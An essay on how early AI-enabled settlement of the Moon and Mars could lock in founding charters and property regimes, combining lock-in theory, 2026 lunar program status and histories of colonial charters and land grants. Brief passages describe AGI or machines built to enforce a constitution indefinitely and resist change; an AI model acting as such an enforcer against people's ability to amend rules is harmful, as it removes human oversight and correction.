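# Early AI-enabled space settlement and the risk of locking in values and institutions

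## What lock-in means, and where space settlement stands in late 2026

Space settlement means founding permanent communities away from Earth, whether on the Moon, on Mars or, one day, around other stars. No such community exists yet. Governments and companies intend to send robots first and people later, and whoever arrives first will need rules about who may use which land, who settles disputes and who may change the rules. On Earth, some colonial founding rules outlasted everyone who wrote them, while others collapsed within a few decades. The question is when a settlement's first rules become hard to change, and whether AI would make them harder to change.

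Most of the rules at issue belong to either a *founding charter* or a *property regime*. A founding charter is the document that creates a settlement's government and sets out who may change its rules. It usually contains an *amendment rule*, the procedure for lawfully changing the charter. A property regime is the set of rules on who may hold, use or sell land and resources, and who may exclude others from them.

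### Lock-in and path dependence

This kind of narrowing is usually called *lock-in*. The most careful definition comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), an essay on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work people do) could keep an institution faithful to one set of goals for millions of years. On this definition, a feature of the world locks in at a given moment if there is real uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less uncertainty afterward, with far fewer outcomes having more than a trivial probability.

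Suppose that before a lunar town has a charter, four different property regimes each have a 25% chance of prevailing there in the long run. If the founders adopt one of them and its chance rises to 95%, that is a lock-in event. If its chance rises only to 30%, they have locked in very little.

The definition is based on what a well-informed observer could forecast, so things can keep changing after lock-in. Lock-in can also happen without anyone intending it. In one of the essay's examples, many independent groups send out waves of colonists in different directions until coordination among all of them becomes permanently infeasible. No one writes or enforces a rule, but people lose the chance to decide anything together.

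Other writers define lock-in by how hard it is to escape. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) applies the term to a civilization whose key features are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that this doesn't specify who is unable to make the change, which matters if the settlement's enforcers are machines designed to oppose change. *What is lock in*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a definition by Stafforini and Vandermerwe that requires only that some property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time, regardless of how hard it would be to change.

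The philosopher William MacAskill criticizes both approaches in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Defining lock-in as a state no one can leave excludes cases he considers central, in which rulers could change their minds at any time but never do. If lock-in instead means a state that persists, a loose standard of persistence includes cases that don't belong, while a strict one excludes a society stuck forever in cycles of boom and bust.

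MacAskill therefore prefers to talk about "persistent path-dependence". Path dependence is the dependence of later outcomes on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. To count as persistent in MacAskill's sense, an effect has to meet three conditions:

- It could easily not have happened, had history gone a little differently.
- It can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilization.
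- It changes, in a direction someone could predict, how good or bad the future should be expected to be.

The last condition matters because a founder's choice might alter the next million years and still give nobody a reason to prefer one option over another, if no one can tell which leads somewhere better. MacAskill also concedes that the two terms mean nearly the same thing, since lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it is a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp threshold for "large". It therefore makes more sense to ask how far a charter narrows the future, and for how long, than whether it locks the future in.

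Lock-in can also be good. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people might want to make some basic human rights permanent, and that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They acknowledge that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the considered view of a society that is still willing to reconsider. For a settlement, much of that difference depends on how its rules can be amended. The economist Alexander William Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, similarly argues that the rules for making rules have to be adaptable, because the knowledge needed to govern a community is scattered among its members, who discover good rules as they go.

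### What persists, and how

Values, institutions and the distribution of property can each persist while the others change. *Values* are what people or AI systems are trying to achieve, *institutions* are the bodies and procedures through which they decide, and the *distribution of property* is who holds what. A lunar town could replace its company board with an elected council and still leave every plot with the heirs of the first claimants. It could also keep its council for two centuries while the members came to believe the opposite of what the founders believed. MacAskill puts most weight on values, including any process they contain for their own revision, and much less on whether a particular regime survives. Someone who has to rent a plot from the founders' heirs might give more weight to the distribution of property.

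A founding rule can persist because the people who gain from it defend it. A company holding the best-lit ridge near the lunar south pole, for example, would have good reason to fight any proposal to share it. The law can also make a rule hard to change. Salter revisits a model lease that Spencer MacCallum drafted in 1996 for an imaginary orbital community. The lease grants sites in perpetuity and promises never to tax the leaseholder, so later residents who wanted a tax would first have to undo a contract. Finally, a rule can persist because people build around it. Once landing pads, power cables and habitats follow one map of plots, redrawing the map means moving the pads and cables.

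Short-lived advantages can lead to longer ones. MacAskill describes a government that can very probably hold power for 10 years, uses those years to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. This process is called "lock-in escape velocity", and it implies that the point of no return may come well before anyone has the means to hold power forever.

Escape velocity, however, requires control to keep getting more reliable over time. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, the chance that ten steps in a row succeed, which would cover about 10,000 years, is only about 35%, and it keeps falling toward zero with more steps. If instead the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves with every step, the chance of never failing settles at about 81%. Human governments have seldom achieved this kind of improvement. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list the usual causes of their failure: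 foreign intervention, the aging and death of leaders, new technologies that favor new values, and internal rebellion. An early lunar base would be especially exposed to foreign intervention because it could not hold out for long against whoever sends its supplies.

### What AI adds

AI could change this by letting machines build a place before anyone lives in it. China's planned lunar station will begin as a robotic base and become permanently habitable only after 2035, according to SpaceNews. Chen Jie, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a symposium in December 2025 that the station depends on local resources, groups of machines that manufacture together, and fully autonomous operation, as Global Times (2025) reported. If that works, the first residents will move into a layout that was built and paid for before anyone could consult them.

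Using rovers to push rocks into protective berms on the Moon has not worked yet. In Scientific American's *Inside NASA's 'very ambitious' moon base plan*, the robotics engineer Kenneth Stafford explains that rovers struggle to get enough traction in lunar gravity, which is one-sixth of Earth's. Stafford thinks packing down the soil for a landing pad looks easier, because the soil compresses readily, at least in simulations.

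A radio signal takes a little over a second to reach the Moon, but between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. The delay to the Moon is short enough for people on Earth to stay in charge of machines there if they want to. A machine on Mars that reaches the same ice deposit as another operator's machine cannot wait for instructions before every action. It will act on priorities that its designers chose in advance, and those priorities will work as a kind of local law until someone changes them.

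The largest change would be self-copying industry, meaning machines that mine material and make more machines. First-mover advantage, a lasting gain from acting before others, would then compound. If two rivals each double their capacity every year, a three-year head start makes the leader eight times larger, and the ratio holds for as long as both keep doubling. If equipment is shipped from Earth instead, a latecomer with more money can catch up by buying more launches. Nobody has built self-copying industry anywhere. Nor has anybody built AGI that enforces a constitution indefinitely, the possibility that most concerns Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman.

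### The lunar programs

NASA announced its Moon Base program on March 24, 2026. The agency's public account of the program, *Moon Base* (2026), divides the work into three phases. Until 2029, robotic missions explore the region around the lunar south pole and test technology. From 2029 to 2032, NASA begins to deploy power, communications and cargo transport. From 2032, it assembles a permanent outpost where astronauts can live and work for extended periods. Scientific American describes an 11-year, $30 billion plan with 79 launches, 73 landers, four habitat modules and a 20-kilowatt nuclear reactor. It gives 2036 as the date for the permanent outpost.

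The crew of Artemis II flew around the Moon in April 2026 without landing. Before that flight, NASA had turned the next mission, Artemis III, into a test in Earth orbit, where the crew will try to dock with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are developing. The first landing is planned for Artemis IV in 2028. By the end of April, the orbital test had slipped to late 2027 (*Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027*, 2026), and in October NASA still had no firm launch date for it (Wall, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*, 2026). NASA still aims to land in 2028 and will choose between the two landers once testing shows which is better (CBS News, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, 2026).

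The robotic missions are late as well. At the start of 2026, NASA expected up to four commercial robotic landers to launch that year. *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) reports that none had launched by October 26 and that three of the four had slipped into 2027. Only one of the four missions flown under the same NASA program in earlier years fully succeeded. Even so, on November 7 NASA selected eight companies to compete for up to $10 billion in further lunar deliveries.

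China aims to land astronauts on the moon by 2030. In May 2026, David reported for Space.com that the Long March-10 rocket still needed verification flights and that the crew capsule and lander had not yet flown. Two robotic missions, Chang'e-7 and Chang'e-8, are to establish a basic form of the International Lunar Research Station at the lunar south pole. As of April, Chang'e-8 was due to launch around 2028 or 2029 (CGTN, 2026). In late August, Chinese officials called off the launch of Chang'e-7 hours before liftoff, and the mission will not fly before 2027. *China on Track to Land Taikonauts on Moon by 2030* reports that Wu Weiren, the chief designer of China's lunar exploration program, has given 2035 as the date for a "basic model" of the station.

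NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, was relieved that Chang'e-7 was delayed. Foust reports him saying that the lander, which was heading for Shackleton crater, could have "potentially denied access to some of the most interesting spots". The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars any nation from claiming lunar territory, so he must have been worried about physical presence, not legal title. He also had a reason to stress this worry, since he has said that NASA's freedom to carry out its strategy "is based on China". His comment about access is weak evidence that one lander could shut others out of a crater, but better evidence that officials already think the order of arrival could decide who uses the best sites.

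None of this amounts to a settlement. The longest anyone has stayed on the Moon is about three days, during Apollo 17 in 1972. Salter distinguishes settlements from outposts by ownership and residence. By that standard, NASA's base would be an outpost because it would be government property staffed by rotating government employees, much like a space station. Government and company statements are more ambitious. On November 3, 2026, the White House proclaimed the solar system open to "the establishment of a permanent presence by American citizens", and SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing describes factories on the Moon. An outpost can still establish rules that outlast it, particularly about who may land, dig or drive near whose equipment. But rotating employees have no land to inherit and no local government to capture, so they have fewer of the usual reasons to defend a founding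 rule.

### Lunar bases and other stars

Claims about lunar bases rest on different kinds of evidence from claims about settling other stars. The evidence on lunar bases includes budgets, contracts, failed landings and missed dates, and within a decade it will be clear whether the outposts exist. Lunar bases can also be compared with historical colonies, because they would have a distant sponsor, human staff and a long supply line, as many colonies did.

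The case for settling other stars rests on calculations and conditional arguments. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. He is estimating energy needs, not whether anyone can build the spacecraft, and his broader case assumes that AGI arrives within a lifetime and sets off explosive technological growth. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also argue mainly about what is feasible rather than what is likely. They think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens, but they acknowledge they cannot rule out every source of drift in an AI system's goals.

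The stakes differ, as does the evidence. A bad rule at a lunar base might burden a few hundred people for a few decades, and their governments on Earth could overrule it. With a bad rule for dividing up the stars, there might be no higher authority to appeal to. We can learn almost nothing about that second problem from delays to a robotic lander in 2026, and even a sound calculation about interstellar probes is almost no help in predicting who will control the ice at Shackleton crater.

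## Rhode Island, Carolina, Georgia and Pennsylvania: four founding charters and what became of them

The English colonies of North America are the nearest precedents for a remote settlement with a written founding charter. Backers in London wrote or approved each charter, settlers had to live under it, and getting an answer from across the Atlantic could take months. Rhode Island kept its charter of 1663 for 180 years and gave it up only after an armed rebellion. The owners of Carolina declared their constitution of 1669 unalterable, and the settlers never accepted it. Georgia's trustees banned slavery in 1735 and lifted the ban about fifteen years later. Pennsylvania's charter of 1701 included a rule for amending it and stayed in force until the American Revolution.

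### Rhode Island's fixed seats

Charles II granted Rhode Island's charter in July 1663, and it was liberal for its time. The colonists could elect their own governor and assembly, and the king promised that nobody would suffer for religious opinions. In MultiEd's text of the *Charter Of Rhode Island*, the colonists call their plan for a state with full religious liberty a "livelie experiment". Arthur May Mowry's *The Dorr War or the Constitutional Struggle in Rhode Island* (1901) describes how they received the charter that November. A captain read it aloud to a crowd at Newport and held up the royal seal, and the meeting voted to thank the king.

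The charter also fixed "forever hereafter" how many deputies each town could send to the assembly: six for Newport, four each for Providence, Portsmouth and Warwick, and two for every other town. It had no amendment rule, so nobody had a clearly lawful way to change those numbers.

At first this mattered little. In 1708, Newport and Providence each had roughly 360 residents for every deputy. Then Providence and the mill towns around it grew, while the farming towns barely did. The population figures in *The Dorr War* give the following picture:

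| Town | Deputies | Residents per deputy, 1708 | Residents per deputy, 1840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providence | 4 | 362 | 5,793 |
| Smithfield | 2 | not yet a town | 4,757 |
| Jamestown | 2 | 103 | 182 |

A resident of Jamestown had about 3.5 times the representation of a resident of Providence in 1708, and about 32 times as much in 1840. The colony created new towns with two deputies each until there were 31 towns, but it could divide a growing city only so far. By 1840, sixteen towns with a combined population of 22,995 elected 34 of the 72 representatives, while Providence elected four with a population of 23,172.

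Reformers also complained that too few men could vote. Mowry shows that this restriction came from the assembly, although many people then and since have blamed the charter. The charter let the assembly admit whomever it liked as "freemen", or members of the colony's company, and in 1723–24 the assembly decided that a freeman had to own land worth £100. It raised the figure to £400 by 1746, cut it to £40 in 1760 and settled on $134 in 1798. These changes probably followed the value of colonial money. The eldest son of a qualified landowner could vote without owning land himself.

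The land test kept a much larger share of men from voting once many of them worked in mills instead of on farms. Providence College's *Dorr Rebellion Documentary Transcript* (2026) puts the share of white male citizens who could vote at nearly 80% in the Revolutionary period and 40% by 1840. Mowry's figures imply a slightly higher share, with about 10,000 freemen among 18,000 to 23,000 potential voters.

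The assembly could have abolished the land test at any time. In 1811 its upper house passed a bill to give the vote to men who paid tax or served in the militia, but the lower house set it aside. The lack of an amendment rule protected the allocation of seats, while the land test survived because the men it favored had the power to repeal it. The two grievances also reinforced each other, since the overrepresented farming towns elected most of the assembly and landowners elected all of it. In 1797 the lawyer George Burrill told an audience that to ask this legislature for equal representation was "to require the majority to surrender their power".

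The voters were no keener on a new constitution. Freemen declined to call a convention in 1821 and again in 1822. In 1824 they rejected a draft by 3,206 votes to 1,668, with most of the rural towns against it, according to the Rhode Island history site Small State Big History. A convention in 1834 broke up because too few delegates kept attending. Most people also found life under the charter tolerable, which must have helped it last. Elisha Potter, a congressman who opposed the reformers, boasted that the state had levied no direct taxes for twenty years, and Mowry doubts that many nonvoters felt badly oppressed.

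Connecticut's royal charter was so similar to Rhode Island's that Mowry thinks Rhode Island's was a copy of it, yet Connecticut replaced its charter in 1818 without a fight. The lack of an amendment rule therefore cannot fully explain what happened in Rhode Island. The missing rule left people unsure who had the right to make a new constitution, and that became dangerous once a large group no longer trusted the legislature to do it.

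### Two constitutions and two governors

In 1840, reformers founded the Rhode Island Suffrage Association on the principle that a majority of the state's citizens could adopt a constitution without asking the legislature. Francis Wayland, the president of Brown University, objected that if people could overturn a government this way, no constitution was "worth the parchment on which it is written". The reformers replied that the people could never give up the right to change their government, even by their own vote.

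In February 1841 the legislature called a convention to write a new constitution, but only freemen could elect the delegates. It later adjusted the number of delegates so that Providence would have six times as many as Jamestown, though it had 63 times as many people. In June it rejected, by 52 votes to 10, a bill to let nearly all adult male citizens take part.

The reformers held their own People's Convention that October. Its leading figure was Thomas Wilson Dorr, a lawyer from one of the state's richest families. The convention dropped the land test but kept Black men from voting, over Dorr's strong objections. In the vote that followed, 13,944 people approved the People's Constitution and only 46 opposed it, because opponents stayed away. The organizers estimated that 23,142 men were eligible, so by their count a majority of all eligible men had approved it. But 2,373 invalid ballots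 would have erased that majority. A hostile newspaper listed more than 550 in Newport alone, while a witness on the reformers' side admitted to fewer than 200 there. Mowry, who went through the returns, concludes that nobody can tell whether the majority was real.

The official convention finished its own constitution in February 1842. It offered nearly the same franchise, but it was stricter about residence and kept the land test for naturalized citizens. It would have lawfully given the reformers most of what they wanted, but their leaders told supporters to reject it, and it failed by 8,689 votes to 8,013.

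Mowry's colleague Albert Bushnell Hart writes in the book's introduction that, in Mowry's view, steady public protest would have achieved about as much as rebellion did. That is hard to reconcile with the timing. In January 1842, weeks after the People's vote, a motion to let native-born male citizens vote failed by only 37 to 30, whereas the broader bill of the previous June had lost by 42 votes. Mowry also thinks the unauthorized vote had pushed the conservatives into concessions. The threat of a rival government seems to have helped, even if the later attempt to install one by force did not.

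The People's party held elections in April 1842, although the assembly had made taking part a crime, and Dorr became governor unopposed. Rhode Island now had two governors and two legislatures. Dorr's legislature sat for two days in May and never met again. On the night of May 17, Dorr led about 230 men and two Revolutionary War cannon to the state arsenal in Providence, where his father, brother and uncle were among the defenders. According to Providence College, the cannon failed to fire in the foggy air and everyone ran. Dorr tried to reconvene his legislature in the village of Chepachet that summer, but sent his few supporters home when nearly 3,000 militiamen came after them. Under martial law, the charter government arrested more than 260 people.

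After it won, the charter government called another convention to replace the charter. It let a wider electorate, including Black men, vote on the new constitution, which took effect in May 1843. Dorr received a life sentence for treason in 1844 and spent twenty months in prison.

Some of the old arrangement survived in the new constitution. It capped Providence at one-sixth of the seats in the lower house, and until 1888 naturalized citizens had to own $134 worth of land to vote in state elections. It finally included an amendment rule, but two successive legislatures and then three-fifths of the voters had to approve any change.

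### Luther v. Borden

The question of which government had been lawful in 1842 reached the United States Supreme Court through a trespass suit. On June 29 of that year, militiamen had broken into the home of Martin Luther, a supporter of Dorr, to arrest him, and Luther sued them. If the People's Constitution was in force by then, the charter government could not have given the militiamen lawful orders.

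The Supreme Court decided *Luther v. Borden* in 1849. Chief Justice Roger Taney began his opinion, published by Justia, by explaining that a ruling for Luther would void every tax, salary and court judgment under the charter government in that period. He reasoned that a state court could not rule that the government had no authority, because the judge's own authority came from that government.

Taney also saw no way for a court to establish whether a majority had adopted the People's Constitution. The court would first have to decide who was entitled to vote on it, and the only law on that question was the land test, which the reformers rejected. The court could not order a census of landowners. Two juries might also disagree on the same evidence, so that the state's government would be lawful in one case and unlawful in the next.

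Taney concluded that the Constitution leaves the choice between rival state governments to Congress, and that Congress had let the president decide which side to support in an emergency. President John Tyler had recognized the charter government and prepared to send troops if needed. Taney accepted that the people of a state may change their government whenever they please, but he held that whether they had done so was a political question and that the courts had to accept the politicians' answer. Justice Levi Woodbury agreed that the question was political and dissented only over martial law.

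Luther's case shows why an amendment rule is worth having even if people seldom use it: courts can use it to judge whether a change is valid. Rhode Island's charter had no such rule, so the dispute passed to an outside power and ended when that power announced which side it would back. A Moon settlement without an amendment rule would presumably have to rely on its sponsoring government to settle such a dispute.

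### Carolina's unalterable constitution

The founders of Carolina tried to decide much more in advance. Charles II had given the territory to eight allies, known as the Lords Proprietors, who issued the Fundamental Constitutions in 1669. The philosopher John Locke's part in them is uncertain. EBSCO's *The Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina* credits him with the draft, while Michalak, in *Carolina returns*, notes that the proprietors paid him to make copies and treats the document as theirs. In the opening lines, reproduced in The Great Thinkers' *Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina*, the proprietors said they wanted a government agreeable to the monarchy and hoped to "avoid erecting a numerous democracy".

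Carolina's Fundamental Constitutions of 1669 planned a society of nobles with invented titles, freemen, "leet-men", who were much like serfs, and slaves. The proprietors declared the document the unalterable form of government forever. *Precepts for Colonial Government Set, 1669* (2016), from the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources, reports that it had 111 provisions, many of them impractical, and was never popular with residents.

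The settlers' assembly never ratified the Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina. The proprietors revised the document in 1682, suspended it in 1690, and revised it again in 1698. Colonists resisted these changes by citing a clause meant to bind them. They said they recognized only the version of July 1669, because the proprietors had sealed it as unalterable.

Accounts differ on whether any of the Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina took effect. EBSCO treats the plan as never having been put into practice, but the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources notes that its Palatine Court operated for about fifty years. The proprietors could set up a court by themselves, but they could not create a class of serfs when poor farmers could find land elsewhere.

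Slavery took hold, but the constitution probably had little to do with it. Planters from Barbados brought slavery to what became South Carolina, and it served their interests whether or not they accepted the rest of the constitution. In 1719 the settlers there overthrew the proprietors' government.

### Georgia's ban on slavery

Georgia was founded as an alternative to neighboring South Carolina. George II signed its charter on April 21, 1732. According to New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Trustee Georgia, 1732-1752*, James Oglethorpe had led a parliamentary inquiry into London's prisons and wanted to give released debtors a new start in Georgia. A board of trustees would govern the colony from London for 21 years, and then control would pass to the Crown.

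No one could receive more than 500 acres in Georgia. Most settlers who came at the trustees' expense received 50 acres, which they could leave only to a male heir. The trustees banned slavery in 1735, in an act separate from the charter, mostly for military reasons. They wanted a border colony of small farmers who could fight the Spanish in Florida, and enslaved people had good reason to escape there because Spain promised them freedom.

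Many settlers in Savannah hated these rules. In December 1738 more than a hundred of them petitioned to be allowed slaves and full ownership of their land, arguing that they could not compete with Carolina's planters. Patrick Tailfer, a Scottish doctor, helped lead this group, which became known as the Malcontents. Thomas Stephens, whose father was the trustees' secretary in Georgia, took the campaign to Parliament. Other settlers defended the ban on slavery. Scottish Highlanders at Darien called perpetual slavery "shocking to human Nature" in a January 1739 petition, and German-speaking Protestants at Ebenezer also asked the trustees to keep the ban.

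The trustees held out for a decade but could not govern well. University of Georgia Press' *Foreword to the Reissue* lists some of their difficulties. Every law needed the king's approval, which took a long time, and approval for a governor was so hard to get that the trustees never appointed one. According to an account in the Digital Library of Georgia, the trustees were also at fault because they defended failing rules when they should have adapted them, and then lost interest in the colony.

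By the late 1740s, settlers were bringing in enslaved workers from Carolina, and local officials were ignoring it. Britain had beaten back a Spanish invasion in 1742, which weakened the military case for the ban. In 1750 the trustees agreed to lift it, and slavery became legal on January 1, 1751. They handed the colony to the Crown in 1752, shortly before their 21-year term ended.

Slavery was far worse than the ban it replaced and much harder to remove. Georgia had fewer than 500 enslaved people in 1750 and about 18,000 by 1775. Slaveholders gained the wealth and political power to protect slavery, which ended only with the Civil War. The ban had never created a comparable group of defenders. Its supporters at Darien and Ebenezer were few, and the colony had no elected assembly where they could have voted to keep it.

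An amendment rule would not have saved Georgia's ban on slavery, and an elected assembly might well have repealed it sooner. The people with the most to lose from repeal had no say in it, and most of them had not yet reached Georgia. Making a settlement's rules easy to change is therefore not enough, because residents can use that freedom to adopt a rule that is much harder to undo, at the expense of people who have no vote.

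### Pennsylvania's amendment rule

As sole proprietor of Pennsylvania, William Penn could have imposed a constitution, but his first Frame of Government, in 1682, allowed changes with the consent of the governor and six-sevenths of the colony's council and assembly. Historians often cite this as the first clause in a written constitution to provide for amendments. Penn and the colonists used this freedom to adopt a second frame in 1683. A deputy governor issued another in 1696, and in 1701 Penn granted the Charter of Privileges, which lasted 75 years, according to Teaching American History's *Charter of Privileges Granted by William Penn, Esq., to the Inhabitants*.

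Liberty Fund's *1701*, an introduction to that charter, stresses that Penn worked closely with the assembly while writing his constitutions, which made their acceptance certain. The settlers got annual elections and a stronger legislature. The six-sevenths rule stayed but now applied to a single-chamber assembly, so in a meeting of 35 members, six could block any change.

Penn put liberty of conscience first and declared that this article, unlike the others, should remain without alteration forever. But the same article limited public office to Christians, so he made that exclusion permanent along with the protection. Watt (2022), in *Pennsylvania Charter of Privileges*, counts the exclusion among the charter's limits.

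The charter also provided for two changes that Rhode Island's did not. The three southern counties could leave and form their own legislature, which they did in 1704, eventually becoming Delaware, and the governor and assembly could add seats by ordinary agreement. Even so, the older eastern counties kept most of the seats as settlers filled the west, much as Rhode Island's landowners kept a property requirement for voting that they were free to repeal. In 1776, revolutionary committees bypassed the assembly and called a convention to write a new constitution, ignoring the six-sevenths rule.

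Later founders tried different thresholds for amendment. Maryland's constitution of 1776 required two successive legislatures to approve an amendment, with an election in between. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required every state to agree, and in 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked a plan to let Congress tax imports. The framers of 1787 ignored that rule and provided that their Constitution would take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. They also lowered the threshold for later amendments to two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

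Founders also continued to protect particular clauses from change, for better and worse. Delaware's constitution of 1776 barred anyone from holding newly imported Africans in slavery, and declared that nobody should ever violate that article. The article did nothing for people already enslaved there, and slavery lasted in Delaware until 1865. The framers of the United States Constitution used the same device to protect the slave trade, barring any amendment that would affect it before 1808.

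### Consent, distance and neighbors

Rhode Island and Pennsylvania, where the settlers agreed to the charter, kept it far longer than Carolina or Georgia kept theirs. Consent may explain less of this than it seems to, because charters that gave settlers power were both easier to accept and easier to live under. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of consent from the effect of that power. The consent given at Newport in 1663 also meant little to a mill worker in 1840, whose only connection to it was that the charter still determined his town's representation.

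Where the enforcers lived mattered a great deal. Local militiamen and officeholders defended Rhode Island's charter, and many of them would have lost influence under a new one. Carolina's proprietors and Georgia's trustees had to rely on people an ocean away who often wanted the opposite of what they were instructed to do. Founders with machines to enforce their rules on the spot would not have to rely on such people.

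The example of neighboring colonies could undermine good rules as well as bad ones. Georgia's settlers saw that Carolina's planters had slaves and demanded them too. Rhode Island's reformers saw that men in Massachusetts could vote without owning land and demanded the same right. Discontented colonists could also move, which limited how much any founder could ask of them. The first residents of a lunar or Martian town will have few neighboring settlements to compare with their own, and moving to another will be much harder.

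## Prince Edward Island and Rupert's Land: territory granted before it was settled

Settlers who dislike their government can sometimes replace it, as the Carolinians did in 1719. Land is harder to take back, because the owner can sell it to someone who had no part in the original bargain. In 1767 the British government gave away almost all of Prince Edward Island, and 108 years passed before the islanders could force the remaining large owners to sell. In 1670 Charles II gave a trading company about a third of what is now Canada, and the company held it for two centuries. Neither government had seen much of the land it gave away or asked the people who lived there.

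### The lottery of 1767

Britain gained Prince Edward Island from France in the Treaty of Paris of 1763. British forces had already deported most of the Acadians, the island's French-speaking settlers, but the Indigenous Mi'kmaq still lived there. By 1766 surveyors had divided its 1.4 million acres into 67 lots of about 20,000 acres each. Officials in London then raffled off the lots in a single day. The Earl of Carnarvon, the colonial secretary, told the UK Parliament in 1875 that the lottery gave "a curious picture of the Colonial administration of the day".

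According to the historian Rusty Bittermann's *Lady Landlords and the Final Defence of Landlordism on Prince Edward Island*, about 100 people received a lot or a share of one, many as a reward for helping to conquer New France. In return, they had to bring in settlers and pay the Crown a quitrent, a small yearly charge on the land. If an owner failed to do so, the Crown could take the land back, a process called *escheat*. Most owners leased out farms instead of selling them, so the people who cleared the forest became tenants. The usual rent was about a shilling an acre, according to the Supreme Court of Canada case *Kelly vs Sulivan*.

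The government had meant the land to reward the conquerors of New France, but the winners began selling almost immediately. Laurence Sulivan, who had made a fortune in India and chaired the East India Company, bought the rights to one lot before the Crown had issued the grant. By 1783, sixteen years after the lots were awarded, he owned four of them, roughly 80,000 acres, which made his estate one of the largest on the island.

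### Why owners kept land they had not settled

Most owners failed to settle their lots as promised. In 1833, 66 years after the lottery, a report found a "very scanty population" on the Sulivan lots. Sulivan's grandson, also named Laurence, would neither sell land nor grant leases, and most of the people on his estate were squatters or tenants he could evict at will.

The island's governor, Walter Patterson, had tried to enforce the conditions early on. In 1781 his government began taking lots from owners who had not paid their quitrents. The Colonial Office in London stopped the seizures in 1783, and Patterson lost his post three years later.

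Yet the Crown did take back most of the large grants in what are now Nova Scotia and New Brunswick. Bittermann explains that it did so mainly because it needed the land for refugees from the American Revolution. Enforcement therefore seems to have depended less on whether owners had broken their promises than on whether the government urgently needed the land. On Prince Edward Island, the people who wanted enforcement were mostly tenants, while many of the owners lived in Britain and could lobby ministers in person.

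A movement for escheat began on the island in 1797. Its supporters won seats in the assembly in 1803 and a majority in 1838, but London refused to cancel the grants. The island gained a government answerable to its assembly in 1851, but London could still veto its laws. In 1855 the assembly passed bills to tax landlords' rents and to compensate evicted tenants for improvements they had made. Landlords, including the younger Laurence Sulivan, petitioned against the bills. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister and Sulivan's brother-in-law, played a central part in blocking both.

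Rhode Island's farming towns could protect their seats because they controlled the legislature, but Prince Edward Island's landlords kept their land even after losing control of the island's legislature, because the British government could overrule it.

### Buying the island back

London would not let the islanders cancel the grants, so their government began to buy the land. An 1853 law allowed it to pay willing landlords up to five shillings sterling an acre and resell the land to tenants. The government bought an estate of about 70,000 acres in 1854 and another of about 62,000 in 1860.

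In 1860 a land commission tried to find a general settlement. Its report, which Carnarvon later read to the House of Lords, described the tenants' wish to own their farms as "beyond the power of reason" and concluded that leases had to become freeholds. Lord Penzance, who spoke for the landlords in the same debate, recalled that the commissioners had proposed a price of 20 times the yearly rent and said that the landlords had been very willing to settle. This is hard to reconcile with Campbell's *History of Prince Edward Island*, which describes how the landlords and the colonial secretary resisted the commission's award. The Crown's lawyers supported them, arguing that the commissioners had no authority to send disputes over price to arbitration.

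Twelve landlords then accepted a milder plan. For ten years, their tenants could buy their farms for 15 years' rent plus any rent unpaid since 1858. On the Sulivan estate, where tenants owed about five years' rent on average, the total price was about 20 years' rent. Tenants bought fewer than 7,000 acres under the plan.

In 1864 tenants formed a Tenant League and withheld their rents to make the landlords sell. Soldiers broke the strike in the fall of 1865, but the island and imperial governments then quarreled over who should pay for them, and neither wanted to use soldiers again. The steamship owner Samuel Cunard, who held about 200,000 acres, had already heard privately that the Colonial Office would stop protecting landlords, along with advice to "make whatever terms you can". His heirs sold the estate in 1866.

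Charlotte Sulivan inherited her family's remaining 66,000 acres that year. The island government offered her $87,500 in 1867, but she turned it down after crossing the Atlantic to inspect the estate and deciding that her tenants were prospering. Bittermann estimates that her leased land brought in about $4,000 a year after costs. The share of the offer for that land, about $66,000, would have earned $2,640 a year at the 4% she expected from a safe investment, or $3,960 at the 6% that the island's own bonds paid. Refusing was therefore reasonable for a cautious investor. She had not broken any promise to the Crown herself, since her great-grandfather had bought the land almost a century earlier.

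Joining Canada finally enabled the islanders to buy out their landlords. Canadian ministers had discussed setting aside $800,000 for this as early as 1866, according to *Our Island Story*, but the island stayed out of the new federation in 1867 and joined in 1873. The terms of union, printed in Justice Canada's *The Province of Prince Edward Island*, allowed it an advance of up to $800,000 for land purchases, about $8.50 for each of its 94,021 residents. Canada also promised the island $45,000 a year because it had no Crown land to raise money from, but would deduct 5% interest on the advance. Interest on the full advance would be $40,000, leaving $5,000 of the yearly payment. The islanders would thus be buying back the land largely with money meant to compensate for its having been given away.

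Joining Canada also moved the veto over the island's laws from London to the governor general in Ottawa. He blocked a compulsory purchase law in 1874 because it lacked impartial arbitration, but reluctantly approved a revised one, the Land Purchase Act of 1875. The act let the island's government buy out anyone with more than 500 acres of leased or unused land. Three commissioners set each price, one chosen by the island's government, one by the landlord and one by the governor general.

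Penzance complained that the commissioners had to consider the rent a landlord had collected rather than the rent owed, and could ask whether the original owners had met their conditions. Most owners had never lost their land over the promises made in 1767, but more than a century later those promises could still reduce the price paid for it.

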